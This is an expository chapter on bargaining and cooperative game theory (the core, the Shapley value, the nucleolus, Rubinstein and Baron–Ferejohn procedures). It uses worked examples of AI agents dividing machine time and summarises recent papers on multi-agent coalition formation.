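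In the American oil industry, several firms often drill into the same field, and it is generally agreed that running each field as a unit would be more efficient. Yet in 1975, more than a century after oil was first discovered in the United States, as many as 60 per cent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent of those in Texas were still not fully unified.

Both theorems assume that parties can refuse after they learn their own values. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that an earlier procedure by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet achieves efficient decisions without a subsidy, but sometimes gives a party that knows its own preferences an expected loss. Parties can avoid this problem by committing to such a procedure before they know whether they will gain. In the example, the three agents could commit before they knew how the update would affect them, since each would then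 expect to gain. The commitment has to be binding, because an agent that later expects to lose will want to leave.

Another remedy is outside information about the size of the total gain. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, considers n parties and a designer who knows that their largest possible total gain, if positive, is between (n − 1)/n × r and r, for some number r. The designer can then make honest reporting the best choice for every party whatever the others report, while reaching an efficient decision, leaving no party worse off and needing no subsidy. Each party's final gain is the total gain minus a fixed charge of (n − 1)/n × r, so each wants the total to be as large as possible. Suppose three parties can gain 27 in total, and the designer knows only that this total is between 20 and 30. The charge is 20, each party gets 7,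 and the remaining 6 must go to someone outside the group. To keep all the money within the group, the designer would have to know the total exactly.

The range has a width of r/n, so the estimate must be more precise when there are more parties. With two parties, the designer may be uncertain by a factor of two, but with ten the lower limit must be 90 per cent of the upper one. Nakamura proves that the ranges cannot be made wider.

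### A mediator who knows only directions

Some parties can say which way they would like to change a proposal but not how much the change is worth to them. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) presents a mediation algorithm for this case, called DiBS, in which the mediator can learn only the direction of change that each agent likes best at any proposal.

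No algorithm can always find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome from only the direction in which each agent wants to move. Suppose two agents choose a number x between 0 and 1. The first agent's loss is x², the second's is (x − 1)², and each loses 1 if they fail to agree. Both rules pick ½. If the first agent's loss is x⁴ instead, the Nash rule picks about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule about 0.62. In both cases the first agent wants to move towards 0 and the second towards 1, so a mediator given only these directions cannot tell the cases apart.

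A simple alternative would be to add up the preferred directions, counting each agent equally, and move the proposal that way. In this example the two directions cancel, so the proposal would stay wherever it started. DiBS therefore gives more weight to agents that are further from their favourite outcomes:

1. Find each agent's favourite outcome and choose a starting proposal.
2. Ask each agent for its preferred direction, and multiply this direction by the distance from the current proposal to the agent's favourite.
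3. Add up the results, move the proposal a small step in the combined direction, and repeat with smaller and smaller steps.

In the example, the pulls balance at ½ for both versions of the first agent's cost. The mediator can estimate the agents' directions without asking for them outright, by proposing small changes and asking each agent whether it prefers the new proposal.

Gupta and colleagues proved that wherever the process stops, no small change benefits everyone to first order. If the agents' costs are strictly convex, meaning that they rise faster the further an outcome is from an agent's favourite, the stopping point is Pareto optimal. The process is guaranteed to converge if the costs are also smooth and curve by at least some minimum amount everywhere. The outcome is symmetric, does not depend on how the agents scale their costs, and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives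 if there is only one stopping point.

This does not contradict Shapley's impossibility result for two parties, because DiBS uses information that he excluded. His argument treats two problems with the same payoffs as identical, whereas DiBS measures distances between decisions. The choice of units therefore matters again. If the agents negotiate a price and a delivery date, measuring the date in hours instead of days can change the outcome.

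DiBS also never uses the disagreement point. When the decision is a single number, it settles on the average of the agents' favourites. If two agents want 0 and a third wants 1, the result is ⅓, even if the third would rather have no deal than accept anything below ½. DiBS protects against agents exaggerating how strong their preferences are, but they can still gain by lying about their favourites. If three agents want 2, 5 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, the outcome is 5, but the third can raise it to about 5.7 by claiming to want 10.

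In one of two experiments by Gupta and colleagues, ten agents chose positions on a plane, each wanting to be near the centre, close to its own group and away from the other group. DiBS and the two standard rules all produced balanced arrangements. Gupta and colleagues then distorted one group's costs without changing their order. The standard rules shifted strongly in that group's favour, while DiBS still gave a fair arrangement. Although this is only one example, it suggests that DiBS can work even when costs are not convex.

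The other experiment tested whether yes-or-no comparisons can replace exact directions. Ten simulated investors with different time horizons and attitudes to risk chose a joint portfolio of 5 to 50 stocks, in 100 random scenarios for each number of stocks. The results came closer to those with exact directions as the mediator asked more questions, and larger portfolios needed more questions. Even when the mediator asked fewer questions per step than there were stocks, the median result was closer than the starting portfolio to the result with exact directions. But a run could take 1,000 steps, so 100 questions per step would mean up to 100,000 questions for each investor, which is feasible for software agents but not for people. The simulated investors always answered honestly, so the experiment does not test how the method performs when agents lie.

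## When some parties can make a deal without the rest

If any two of the three passwords start the shared machine, two agents can make a deal without the third, which the rules so far ignore. Game theorists usually assume transferable utility, meaning that the parties can pay each other in a currency they all value at the same rate. A single number, v(S), then describes what each coalition S can achieve. It is the largest total that the members of S can secure without anyone else's help, and they can divide it however they like.

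On the two-password machine, a lone agent earns 0. A and B together earn 60, because A can run the machine for the whole period and pay B for its password. A and C together also earn 60, while B and C together earn 30. All three together earn 60, the same total as A and one partner.

### The core and when it is empty

If utility is transferable and N is the set of all the parties, a division of v(N) is in the core when the members of every coalition S receive at least v(S) in total.

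Suppose that three parties earn 0 alone, any pair earns 90, and all three together earn V. A division (x1, x2, x3) is in the core only if

x1 + x2 ≥ 90, x1 + x3 ≥ 90 and x2 + x3 ≥ 90.

Each payoff appears in two of these three conditions, so adding the conditions gives 2V ≥ 270, or V ≥ 135. The core is therefore empty if V is below 135. If V is at least 135, equal shares meet all three conditions.

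At V = 120, for example, equal shares are 40 each. Parties 1 and 2 can leave and take 45 each, which leaves party 3 with nothing. Party 3 can then offer party 1 a payoff of 50 and keep 40. Party 2 can respond with a better offer to party 3, and this can continue without end, even though the three parties earn more together than any pair does.

The core of the two-password machine is also empty. A and B must get all 60 between them, which leaves nothing for C, and A and C must get all 60, which leaves nothing for B. But B and C could earn 30 together. If the machine needs all three passwords, pairs earn nothing, and any division of the 60 with no negative payoffs is in the core, so the core doesn't help in choosing among them.

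Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 found the general condition. Give each coalition S other than N a weight λS of zero or more, so that for every party the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if, for all such weights,

Σ λS × v(S) ≤ v(N).

We can read the weights as a timetable. Each member of coalition S spends a fraction λS of its time there, and the coalition earns that fraction of v(S). The core is non-empty exactly when the parties can't earn more under any timetable than by all working together full-time. In the example with three parties, each pair can work together half the time, which yields 3 × ½ × 90 = 135. On the two-password machine, the same timetable yields ½ × (60 + 60 + 30) = 75, which is more than 60. Adding up the core's conditions, weighted by λS, proves the inequality is necessary, and the duality theorem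 of linear programming proves it is sufficient.

Some kinds of cooperation always pass this test. *From Individual to Shared Ownership* (2026) models joint investment by several operators as a linear production game. In such a game, each party brings resources, and every coalition turns resources into value by the same linear technology. The whole group could carry out all the plans in any timetable at once, because the resources those plans need add up to what the group has. One division in the core pays each party for its resources at the prices implied by the group's best plan. AI agents that pool computing time and jobs would fit this model if they could divide the work finely enough.

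Indivisible gains can undo this stability. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four parties in which any two or three can earn one unit and all four can earn two. The only division in the core gives each party half a unit. If the units are whole processors that the parties cannot share, no division is stable.

### The Shapley value

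The core asks what groups could do if they left. Shapley's other proposal, from 1953, asks what each party contributes. The parties join one at a time in a random order, and each receives the amount that it adds to the total on joining. The Shapley value is a party's average payoff over all n! orders:

φi = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain party i, and |S| is the number of members of S. On the two-password machine, A adds 0 if it joins first, 60 if second and 30 if third, so its value is 30. B and C get 15 each.

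Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two parties that add the same amount to every coalition get the same payoff.
- Null player: a party that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the parties play two games, their payoffs in the combined game are the sums of their payoffs in each.

The proof writes any game as a sum of simple games. In each simple game, one group earns or loses a fixed amount if all its members take part, and gets nothing otherwise. Symmetry, efficiency and the null-player axiom require the group's members to share that amount equally. By additivity, each player's payoff in the original game is then the sum of its shares in the simple games.

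These axioms can conflict with stability. Suppose party 1 holds a dataset, and parties 2 and 3 each have a machine that can process it. Party 1 and either partner earn 1 together, all three together also earn 1, and parties 2 and 3 earn 0 without party 1. If party 3 got anything, parties 1 and 2 would share less than 1 and could do better by making a deal without party 3. The same applies to party 2, so the only division in the core is (1, 0, 0).

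The Shapley value is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Party 1 adds 1 in the four of six joining orders where it doesn't join first. Party 2 adds 1 only in the order 1, 2, 3. But this division gives parties 1 and 2 only 5/6 together, so they could leave, earn 1 and share the extra 1/6.

The core's answer, (1, 0, 0), is a reasonable forecast when parties 2 and 3 compete to deal with party 1, but it depends on that competition. Without party 3, any split between parties 1 and 2 would be in the core, so adding a second machine that nobody needs can reduce party 2's payoff to zero. If parties 2 and 3 can commit to negotiating as one, party 1 has no alternative partner, and any split between party 1 and the pair is again stable. So (1, 0, 0) is a poor forecast if one company owns both machines.

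### Convex games

The conflict disappears in convex games, where a party adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller coalition within it. If the parties join one at a time, in any order, and each is paid what it adds, then every coalition S receives at least v(S). When a member of S joins, the earlier members of S are already there, perhaps with others, so by convexity it adds at least as much as it would have added to those earlier members alone. Summed over the members of S, these minimum amounts equal v(S). Each such division is therefore in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions, and an average of divisions in the core is also in the core.

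The game with the three-password machine is convex, and its Shapley value gives each agent 20. The game in which pairs earn 90 is convex only if V is at least 180, because the third party to join must add at least as much as the second. Convexity is sufficient for stability, but it isn't necessary, since equal shares in this game are stable whenever V is at least 135.

When goods come in whole units, rounding the Shapley value can leave some agents with less than they could get without the others, even in a convex game. Suppose that agents 1, 2 and 3 together can obtain two processors, and agents 4 and 5 together can obtain one. The Shapley value is ⅔ of a processor for each of the first three agents and ½ for each of the other two. Giving one processor to each of the three agents with the largest values would leave agents 4 and 5 with none, although together they could have obtained one.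 Czarnecki and colleagues hand out the units one at a time and adjust the remaining agents' claims after each one. They prove that when a convex game has whole-number values, their method rounds every Shapley value up or down to a neighbouring whole number and produces an allocation in the core.

Convexity requires the parties to complement each other, but AI agents often duplicate each other. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) models a pool of language-model agents with overlapping skills, where a second code-checking agent adds less than the first. These diminishing returns are the opposite of convexity, so the theorem doesn't apply, and Eslami leaves open whether the core is empty.

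With diminishing returns, the core is empty unless each agent contributes the same amount no matter who else is present. A division in the core must give each agent at least what it could earn alone, and these amounts add up to more than the whole group earns. For instance, if either of two agents can do a single job worth 1, each could earn 1 alone, but together they also earn only 1. This argument assumes that each agent could sell its work separately. If there is only one buyer, and we count the buyer as a party that can leave surplus agents idle, the core is not empty, because it contains the division in which the buyer keeps everything.

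With so much overlap, it may be better not to bring all the agents together. Eslami simulated 500 tasks with eight available agents. One method kept adding the most useful remaining agent until another would have reduced the net value. It achieved 99.5 per cent of the best possible net value with about two agents per task, while using all eight achieved 38.8 per cent. The method's result fell to as low as 66 per cent when adding agents did not bring the assumed diminishing returns or when its estimates of their value were noisy.

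### The least core and the nucleolus

When the core is empty, we can still look for the divisions that give coalitions the least reason to leave. A coalition's shortfall is v(S), the amount it can earn on its own, minus what its members receive. The least core consists of the divisions that make the largest shortfall as small as possible. When pairs earn 90 and all three parties earn 120, equal shares leave each pair 10 short, and any other division leaves at least one pair more than 10 short. If leaving costs a coalition at least 10, for example because it forfeits a deposit, equal shares become stable.

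On the two-password machine, the least core contains only the division (40, 10, 10), which leaves every pair 10 short of what it could get on its own. The Shapley value, (30, 15, 15), leaves each pair that includes A 15 short, while the pair of B and C has no shortfall.

The least core often contains many divisions. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, selects one of them. It minimises the largest shortfall, then the second largest, and so on, in the same lexicographic way as Imai's rule. If the core is non-empty, the nucleolus is in it.

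Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, show how much the selection can matter. They study how to credit a machine-learning model's inputs for its output. In their example, four useful players contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14, and earn a bonus of 60 when all four are present. Two other players contribute 5 each, but the presence of either one removes the bonus, so the four useful players earn 100 by themselves and all six earn only 50.

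| Division | Useful players | Harmful players | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 7, 9, 13, 15 | 3, 3 | 56 |
| Least core, as a standard solver returned it | 6, 8, 12, 44 | 5, −25 | 30 |
| Least core, smallest sum of squares | 17.5 each | −10, −10 | 30 |
| Nucleolus | 13.5, 15.5, 19.5, 21.5 | −10, −10 | 30 |

The Shapley value gives the two harmful players positive shares because they add a little to most coalitions and do damage in only a few. The solver's division gives these two players different shares although they are identical, so a division in the least core can be as stable as possible and still violate symmetry. The division with the smallest sum of squares gives all the useful players the same share, while the nucleolus preserves the differences in their contributions. Both give each harmful player −10. A negative share makes sense for assigning credit, but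 a party free to leave would not accept one, and the group would do better without that party.

*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) uses the least core to pay people whose work an AI system draws on. When a language model answers a question from several web pages, the parties are the pages' creators. A coalition has a value of 1 if its pages alone are enough for a correct answer, and 0 otherwise. If three pages each contain the answer, each creator gets a third of the reward, which is two thirds less than their page could have earned alone.

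Thirty-two documents can form more than four billion coalitions, which is too many to check. Harris and colleagues start with a few coalitions, compute the best division for those, search for a coalition that it underpays, add that coalition to the list and repeat. On questions with 32 documents each, this typically took about 2,200 calls to a language model and gave divisions as stable as those from an earlier random-sampling method, which took 8,192 calls. Using a language model to suggest the underpaid coalitions reduced the number of calls to between 64 and 145, but the resulting divisions were often less stable and often paid nothing to some documents that contained the answer.

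Even the more thorough searches left about one coalition in a hundred underpaid by at least 0.64 of the total reward. Much of this underpayment is probably unavoidable when several documents contain the same answer. The payments therefore limit the worst underpayment, but creators who can sell their work elsewhere could still have good reason to leave.

Errors in the estimated values can also have large effects. Suppose 16 of 32 creators are together enough for a correct answer, and the judging model wrongly labels the other 16 as enough too. The estimate is wrong for only about one coalition in 65,000, but the smallest achievable shortfall appears to rise from 0 to ½, because two separate groups now each have a claim to the whole reward.

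### Voting games and veto holders

The web-page example is a voting game, in which a coalition either wins and earns 1 or loses and earns 0. The core is non-empty only if some party has a veto, meaning that no coalition can win without it. If a party has no veto, some winning coalition excludes it. In any core division, that coalition must receive the whole prize, so the excluded party gets nothing. If no party had a veto, every party would get nothing and the prize would be left undivided, so the core is empty. If there are veto holders, the core consists of all the ways of dividing the prize among them.

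*Links Are Not Enough* (Uchiyama, 2026) applies this to trade agreements among 80 economies. Pairwise agreements can contradict each other, for example when a product that meets one country's standards needs a new test at the next border. A coalition wins if arrangements among its members can raise a measure of the whole network's consistency to a chosen target. All 80 economies together can reach 0.97. For targets up to 0.071, no economy has a veto and the core is empty. Slightly above that, only Ukraine has a veto, so the core gives it the entire gain. At a target of 0.29, ten economies have vetoes.

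Germany and France are not among the ten. In this model, an economy of any size has a veto if its trading partners fall into separate blocs. The Shapley value is less extreme. When Uchiyama measures the gain by the improvement in consistency, without a target, Ukraine's share is about 9 per cent.

### When the parties cannot pay each other

Without transferable utility, each coalition has a set of feasible outcomes instead of a single value. It has a reason to leave the wider agreement if that set contains an outcome all its members prefer.

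The core is still empty on the two-password machine without payments, because machine time can be divided as money would be. Each agent belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' shares add up to two whole periods, and at least one pair has no more than two thirds of the period. Those two agents could leave, divide the whole period between them, and both gain.

The result can change if coalitions must divide their earnings in a fixed way. Suppose again that pairs earn 90 and all three parties earn 120, but every group has to share equally, with no side payments. If parties 1 and 2 form a pair, each gets 45. Party 3 can no longer offer either of them more than 45, so the pair is stable. This rule ends the cycle of offers, but party 3 gets nothing and the three parties together earn 30 less than they could.

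*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested language models in games with equal sharing of this kind, across 2,400 runs with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all now several generations old. Under an ordinary prompt, the agents formed groups that no single agent wanted to leave for another in 41.8 per cent of cases. A prompt that led them through a five-step comparison of possible groups raised this to 73.2 per cent. This test covers only moves by single agents, so a grouping that passes may still be outside the core.

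### A Shapley rule for unanimous deals

The Shapley value can also divide the gains when every party must consent, if payments are possible. In *Social choice with transfers*, Curello and Jindani (2026) assign each coalition a value equal to the largest total payoff, before payments, that any available option would give its members. Their rule gives each party its Shapley value in the resulting game.

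On the three-password machine, any coalition with A has a claim of 60, B has a claim of 30 with or without C, and C alone has a claim of 20. Curello and Jindani's rule gives A 41⅔, B 11⅔ and C 6⅔. A runs the machine for the whole period and pays the others for giving up their turns. The Nash rule would give each agent 20, because payments make every division of the 60 feasible and put the agents in identical positions. Curello and Jindani's rule differs because it depends on what each agent could have done with the machine on its own.

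This rule is provably the only one that satisfies six axioms: efficiency, anonymity, continuity, additivity, monotonicity and a dummy axiom. Monotonicity requires that improving one option for a single party never harm that party. The dummy axiom requires that a party whose payoff is zero in every Pareto optimal option neither receive nor pay anything. Equal division of the total satisfies every axiom except the dummy axiom.

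Additivity means that the parties get the same result whether they settle independent issues together or separately. It implies super-additivity, but Perles's impossibility theorem does not rule out additivity here, because a common currency makes scale invariance unnecessary.

The claims in this rule measure what a coalition would like to have, not what it could get by leaving. If B could fall back on its old machine, worth 12 to it, it would refuse the 11⅔ that the rule gives it. If two passwords were enough, every pair could gain by leaving. The rule also rewards exaggeration, since C could raise its payment from 6⅔ to 20 by claiming that the machine was worth 50 to it. Curello and Jindani assume that the arbitrator already knows everyone's preferences.

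## Procedures of offers and votes

An arbitrator who knows everyone's preferences can apply a rule. Without an arbitrator, the parties have to make offers and vote on them, and each makes the offers that serve it best. Whether they reach the outcome a rule recommends depends on who may propose, who must consent and what happens after a refusal.

### Two parties taking turns

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two parties who divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal they swap roles, and they continue until someone accepts. Delay makes both parties worse off. In the best-known version, a payoff that arrives one round later is worth only δ times as much, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for patient parties.

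If empty threats are allowed, any division can be an equilibrium. One party could vow to refuse anything below 90 per cent, and the other could then do no better than offer it 90. But if δ is 0.9, getting 90 per cent a round later is worth only 81 per cent today, so the party would accept an offer of 89 per cent despite its threat. Game theorists therefore look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each party's strategy is a best reply from every point in the talks, including points the parties never reach.

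Only one division passes this test, and *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) gives a short proof. Let M be the most and m the least that a proposer can get in any such equilibrium. A responder who waits becomes the next proposer and gets at most M, which is worth δM today, so it accepts anything above δM. The proposer therefore gets at least 1 − δM, so m ≥ 1 − δM. A responder also refuses anything below δm, so M ≤ 1 − δm. Together these give m ≥ 1/(1 + δ) and M ≤ 1/(1 + δ), so the proposer gets exactly 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, they agree at once, and the proposer gets 53 per cent and the responder 47.

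As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and the division approaches the outcome of the Nash rule. If one party is less patient, the limit is a weighted Nash rule in which that party has the lower weight, so the procedure determines the weights that the axioms left open. The division also depends on how delay reduces each party's payoff. Rubinstein showed that if each party instead loses a fixed amount every round, and the first proposer loses less, the first proposer gets everything.

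### Why a third party brings back every division

With three parties who must all consent, subgame perfection no longer settles the division. Avner Shaked found the example that shows this, and John Sutton reported it in 1986. Suppose A, B and C take turns proposing how to divide the 60 that the three-password machine earns when payments are possible. Choose any division, however lopsided, such as (50, 5, 5), and call it the plan. The following strategies support it:

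- Every agent proposes the current plan and accepts any offer worth at least δ times what the plan gives it.
- If a proposer asks for more than the plan gives it, at least one of the other two must be getting less than 30. That agent refuses, and the new plan gives it all 60.

Suppose B proposes equal shares. C would get 20 instead of 5, but under the new plan C would get all 60 in the next round. If δ is at least ½, that promise is worth at least 30 today, so C refuses and B ends up with nothing. B therefore does better to propose (50, 5, 5). The promise to C is credible because any proposer who departs from the new plan is treated the same way.

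Ray describes a version, due to Maria Herrero and Shaked, in which the first agent to refuse makes the next proposal. It works if the discount factor δ exceeds 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of parties, so larger groups need less patience. The threshold is ½ for three parties and 1/9 for ten. For two parties it is 1, which no discount factor can exceed. Ray adds that these punishments can also support wasteful outcomes.

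If the responders vote at the same time, any three-way division is an equilibrium for every δ, so patience doesn't matter. Proving this is an exercise in *Mathematics of Games* (Draque Penso and Maßberg, 2013). If B and C each expect the other to veto an unplanned offer, neither can change the result by voting for it, so both may as well veto. Most models of voting exclude this by assuming that each party votes as if its own vote were decisive.

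Changing the procedure can restore a single outcome. *Multilateral non cooperative bargaining in a general utility space* discusses unanimity procedures whose only equilibrium approaches the Nash rule, including one by Vijay Krishna and Roberto Serrano. In their procedure, a party that likes its offer can take it and leave, while those who refused keep bargaining with the proposer over what remains. If B accepts and leaves, C bargains with A alone. Two-party bargaining has only one equilibrium, so nobody can credibly promise C the whole 60. Lensberg's consistency axiom, which also singled out the Nash rule, describes the same situation, in which a party can leave with a fixed share.

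### Strategies that ignore the past

Most of the literature keeps the simpler procedures and instead restricts the parties to stationary strategies. A party with a stationary strategy makes the same proposal whenever its turn comes and gives the same answer to the same offer, whatever happened earlier. Shaked's strategies are not stationary, because C's answer to an offer of 20 depends on whether B has departed from the plan.

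Suppose that n agents divide a total of 1, a fair draw picks the proposer in each round, and everyone must consent. In a stationary equilibrium, every responder has a threshold t, the least it will accept. If it refuses, it has a 1/n chance of proposing next and keeping 1 − (n − 1)t, and otherwise it gets t. Its threshold equals the average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities and multiplied by the discount factor δ, so t = δ/n. With three agents, a total of 60 and δ = 0.9, each responder gets 18 and the proposer keeps 24. If the first to refuse proposes next, each responder gets about 19.3. As δ approaches 1, each agent's share approaches 20 under both procedures, which matches the Nash rule.

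A stationary equilibrium must withstand every possible deviation, including those that depend on the past, but stationarity restricts what the parties expect of each other. If A's strategy is to ask for a third, B must expect A to ask for a third in the next round, even if A has demanded 60 per cent in each of the last ten. This assumption is hard to defend for people, who learn from such behaviour. It is easier to defend for programs that keep no record of the talks, but many AI agents can read the earlier offers, so their designers cannot simply assume stationarity.

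### Majority votes

In 1989 David Baron and John Ferejohn applied this approach to legislatures, where a proposal needs only a majority. One of three members, drawn at random with equal chances, proposes how to divide a total of 1. The proposal passes if at least two members vote for it. Otherwise, there is a new draw.

The members' positions are identical and they agree at once, so each expects ⅓ before the draw. A member who votes no can therefore expect a share worth δ/3 today, so it accepts any offer of at least δ/3. The proposer needs only one more vote, so it offers δ/3 to one member and nothing to the other, and keeps 1 − δ/3. Under unanimity it needs both votes, so it offers each member δ/3 and keeps 1 − 2δ/3.

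| | Proposer | One responder | Other responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, δ = 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Unanimity, δ = 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Majority, δ close to 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0 |
| Unanimity, δ close to 1 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

Under majority rule, patience doesn't lead to equal shares. The members have only equal chances, as if they had drawn lots for the roles. No member has a veto, so the core is empty, but the procedure still yields a prediction. That prediction depends heavily on stationarity. *Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Majoritarian Bargaining* (2018) shows that without it, the members may agree on any division that gives everyone something, for a suitable δ, and may delay for any length of time.

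Majority rule also changes the value of a good fallback. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) added a risk that talks break down after a failed vote, in which case each party gets its own disagreement payoff. Under unanimity, a party with a higher disagreement payoff always gets more. Under any weaker voting rule, its expected payoff either falls as its disagreement payoff rises, or rises at first and then falls, because proposers prefer partners who will accept less. Experiments with three players supported several of these predictions, but not all.

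The order of proposers can matter even more. *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2019) proves that, in a broad class of such games, the first proposer takes everything if members can rule out enough of the possible next proposers one round ahead, however patient the others are. The proof covers strategies that ignore irrelevant history, as stationary ones do.

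*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three legislators who divide an amount of 1 by majority vote. They vote on at most three proposals, made in turn by Alice, Bob and Carol. Suppose they receive 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 respectively if all three proposals fail. In the last round, Carol would offer Alice 0.2 for her vote and keep 0.8. Because Alice expects only 0.2 from that round, Bob can offer her the same in the round before and leave Carol with nothing. Carol foresees this, so she has no reason to refuse when Alice proposes at the start to keep the whole amount. Carol's strong position in the last round leads Bob to exclude her, which lets Alice win her vote without giving her anything. The 0.4 Carol would receive if all proposals failed makes no difference, although it is the highest of the three payoffs.

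People rarely play this way. Agranov and colleagues tested three-player games of one, two and three rounds with students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of California, Irvine. When Caltech students offered a share to only the weaker partner, they kept on average 77 per cent in one-round games, 69 per cent in two-round games and just over half in three-round games. Equal splits made up 9 per cent of such offers in one-round games and 62 per cent in three-round games. A general taste for fairness can't explain the change, because similar students readily exploited weak partners when the game was simple. In the longer games, many proposers misjudged who was weak and responders gave more weight to fairness, so generous offers were close to the best response to how people voted. Agents that reason reliably through all the rounds might play closer to the theory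 and so reach less equal agreements.

### A procedure that yields several rules

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proposed a procedure in *Bargaining and value* (1996) whose stationary outcome is a different rule for each kind of game. At the start all the parties are active, and each round has three steps:

1. A fair draw picks one active party, which proposes payoffs that the active parties can achieve together.
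2. If all the others accept, they carry out the proposal and the talks end.
3. If anyone refuses, the same parties continue with probability ρ. With probability 1 − ρ the proposer drops out with nothing, and the rest continue without it.

In the two-password machine with payments, A and either partner earn 60, B and C earn 30, and all three earn 60. If one agent drops out, the remaining two divide their total equally on average. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the agents expect (30, 15, 15) while all three are present. When B proposes, C can refuse and expect 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 30 = 16.5, because B then drops out with probability 0.1, leaving C to split 60 with A. A expects 30 from refusing, so B can keep only 13.5 of the 60. When C proposes, B and C swap these payoffs. When A proposes, it pays the others 15 each and keeps 30. The average over the three possible proposers is (30, 15, 15), so the agents'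 expectations are correct.

These payoffs are the Shapley value. In general, a party's expected payoff under the procedure is the average of the amount it adds by joining all the others and the amounts it would get if each other party alone dropped out. For B these amounts are 0, 15 and 30. As ρ approaches 1, every proposal approaches the Shapley value, so it matters less and less who proposes.

If the machine needs all three passwords, nobody can earn anything after one agent drops out. The risk of a dropout then has the same effect as the loss from delay in the unanimity model, and the outcome approaches the Nash rule as ρ approaches 1.

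When coalitions can act alone but parties cannot pay each other, the procedure leads to the value that Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen introduced a few years earlier. Gomes, Hart and Mas-Colell (1997), in *Finite Horizon Bargaining and the Consistent Field*, explain how to find it. If each coalition can trade its members' payoffs at fixed rates, the value is each party's average payoff over all the orders in which the parties could join, where each takes the most it can get while earlier joiners keep what they took. On the two-password machine without payments, the second agent to join takes the whole period and the others get nothing, so each agent gets a third of the time on average. The payoffs are (20, 10, 6⅔), compared with (30, 15, 15) when payments are possible. If the rates of trade vary, one starts with proposed payoffs for each coalition and replaces its frontier with a flat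 one that touches it at those payoffs. The proposal is a Maschler–Owen value if the same calculation on the flat frontiers gives the proposed payoffs.

Hart and Mas-Colell's result limits which rules a choice of procedure can justify. Within a certain class of variations on their procedure, every variation that yields the Shapley value when parties can pay each other must yield the Maschler–Owen value when they cannot.

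The agreement this procedure produces may not be stable if agents can act outside the procedure. The core of the two-password machine is empty, so under any agreement, some pair would gain by leaving. Within the procedure, a pair cannot simply choose to leave, and can make its own deal only if a refusal leads to the third agent dropping out.

A deadline can also change the outcome. Gomes and colleagues allowed at most T rounds, after which everyone gets nothing. If T is large but all the parties will probably still be active at the deadline, the outcome approaches a different point, which for two parties is a solution that Raiffa proposed. If someone would probably drop out long before the deadline, the outcome approaches the Nash rule in pure bargaining and the Shapley value when parties can pay each other. In the remaining games, the outcome may not settle at the Maschler–Owen value even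 when the deadline is distant, as in an example that Gomes and colleagues constructed.

### Delay and agreements that leave someone out

If a proposer is allowed to invite only some of the others, it may prefer a smaller deal that wastes part of the possible gain. Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues (1993), in *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining*, found that this can happen even when merging separate groups always raises their total and the parties are very patient. Agreement can also be delayed, because a party may make an offer it knows the others will refuse if it expects more from the coalition the next proposer will form. In Akira Okada's 1996 model, proposers are drawn at random, which removes this reason for delay when larger groups earn more, but inefficient coalitions can still form.

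Suppose again that any pair can earn 90 and all three parties 120, that a fair draw picks each proposer, and that the talks end when one coalition forms. If all three always agreed, each would expect 40, so a responder would accept no less than 40δ, or 36 when δ = 0.9. A proposer who invited both others would keep 120 − 72 = 48, but one who invited a single partner would keep 90 − 36 = 54, so the three-way agreement is not an equilibrium.

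If only pairs ever formed, each party would expect 30 and, with δ = 0.9, would accept 27 in return for its vote. A proposer would then gain by including the third party, which would add 30 to the total and accept 27. In equilibrium, proposers include the third party just often enough that the least each party will accept is exactly 30. All three agree a third of the time with δ = 0.9, but only about 3 per cent of the time with δ = 0.99. Greater patience therefore makes the waste more common here, because parties demand more for each additional vote.

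If the three parties could earn 135 or more together, they would all agree for every δ, and 135 is also the smallest total at which the core of this game is non-empty. Chatterjee and colleagues showed more generally that, as the parties become more patient, the payoffs in any efficient stationary equilibrium approach a point in the core, so an empty core rules out efficient agreement among very patient parties. Chatterjee and colleagues also proved that in strictly convex games, where each party adds more to larger coalitions, an efficient equilibrium exists if the parties are patient enough.

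### The coalitional Nash solution

In 2010, Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel studied bargaining in which each party is equally likely to propose. They showed that as the parties become more patient, the payoffs in stationary equilibria approach the coalitional Nash solution, which is the division in the core with the largest product of payoffs. This result holds under conditions that make those equilibria efficient in the limit.

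Suppose that three parties earn 60 together, that A and B can earn something without C, and that no other coalition earns anything.

| A and B can earn | Nash rule | Coalitional Nash solution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | (20, 20, 20) | (20, 20, 20) | (25, 25, 10) |
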